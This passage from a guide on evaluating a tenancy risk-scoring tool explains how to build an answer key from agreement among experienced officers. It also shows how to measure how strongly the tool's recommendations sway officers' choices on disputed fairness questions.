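All of these scores need an answer key. To make one, the office could ask five experienced officers to decide each file separately without the tool, then keep the files on which at least four agree. The five should also compare their reasons, because four of them might overlook the note on Mr Doyle's second page. Leaving out disputed files makes the test easier than the job, so the trainer should report how many files the office left out.

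The disputed files are still useful. Suppose one adviser is free and two households both have a score of 60. One has turned down an adviser twice and now asks for help, while the other has never asked before. Officers may agree on every fact and still disagree about whether the earlier refusals should count, and calculating d' cannot resolve that disagreement.

A trainer can instead measure how far the tool moves the decision. Half the officers see the file with a recommendation to help the household that refused before, and the other half see it with a recommendation to help the other household. If 80% of the first group choose the household that refused before, compared with 45% of the second, the recommendation has shifted the choice by 35 percentage points. This doesn't show which officers were right, but managers can ask whether they want a prediction about tenancies to have so much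 influence over a question of fairness. If they then decide how earlier refusals should count, the file can go into the scored set.
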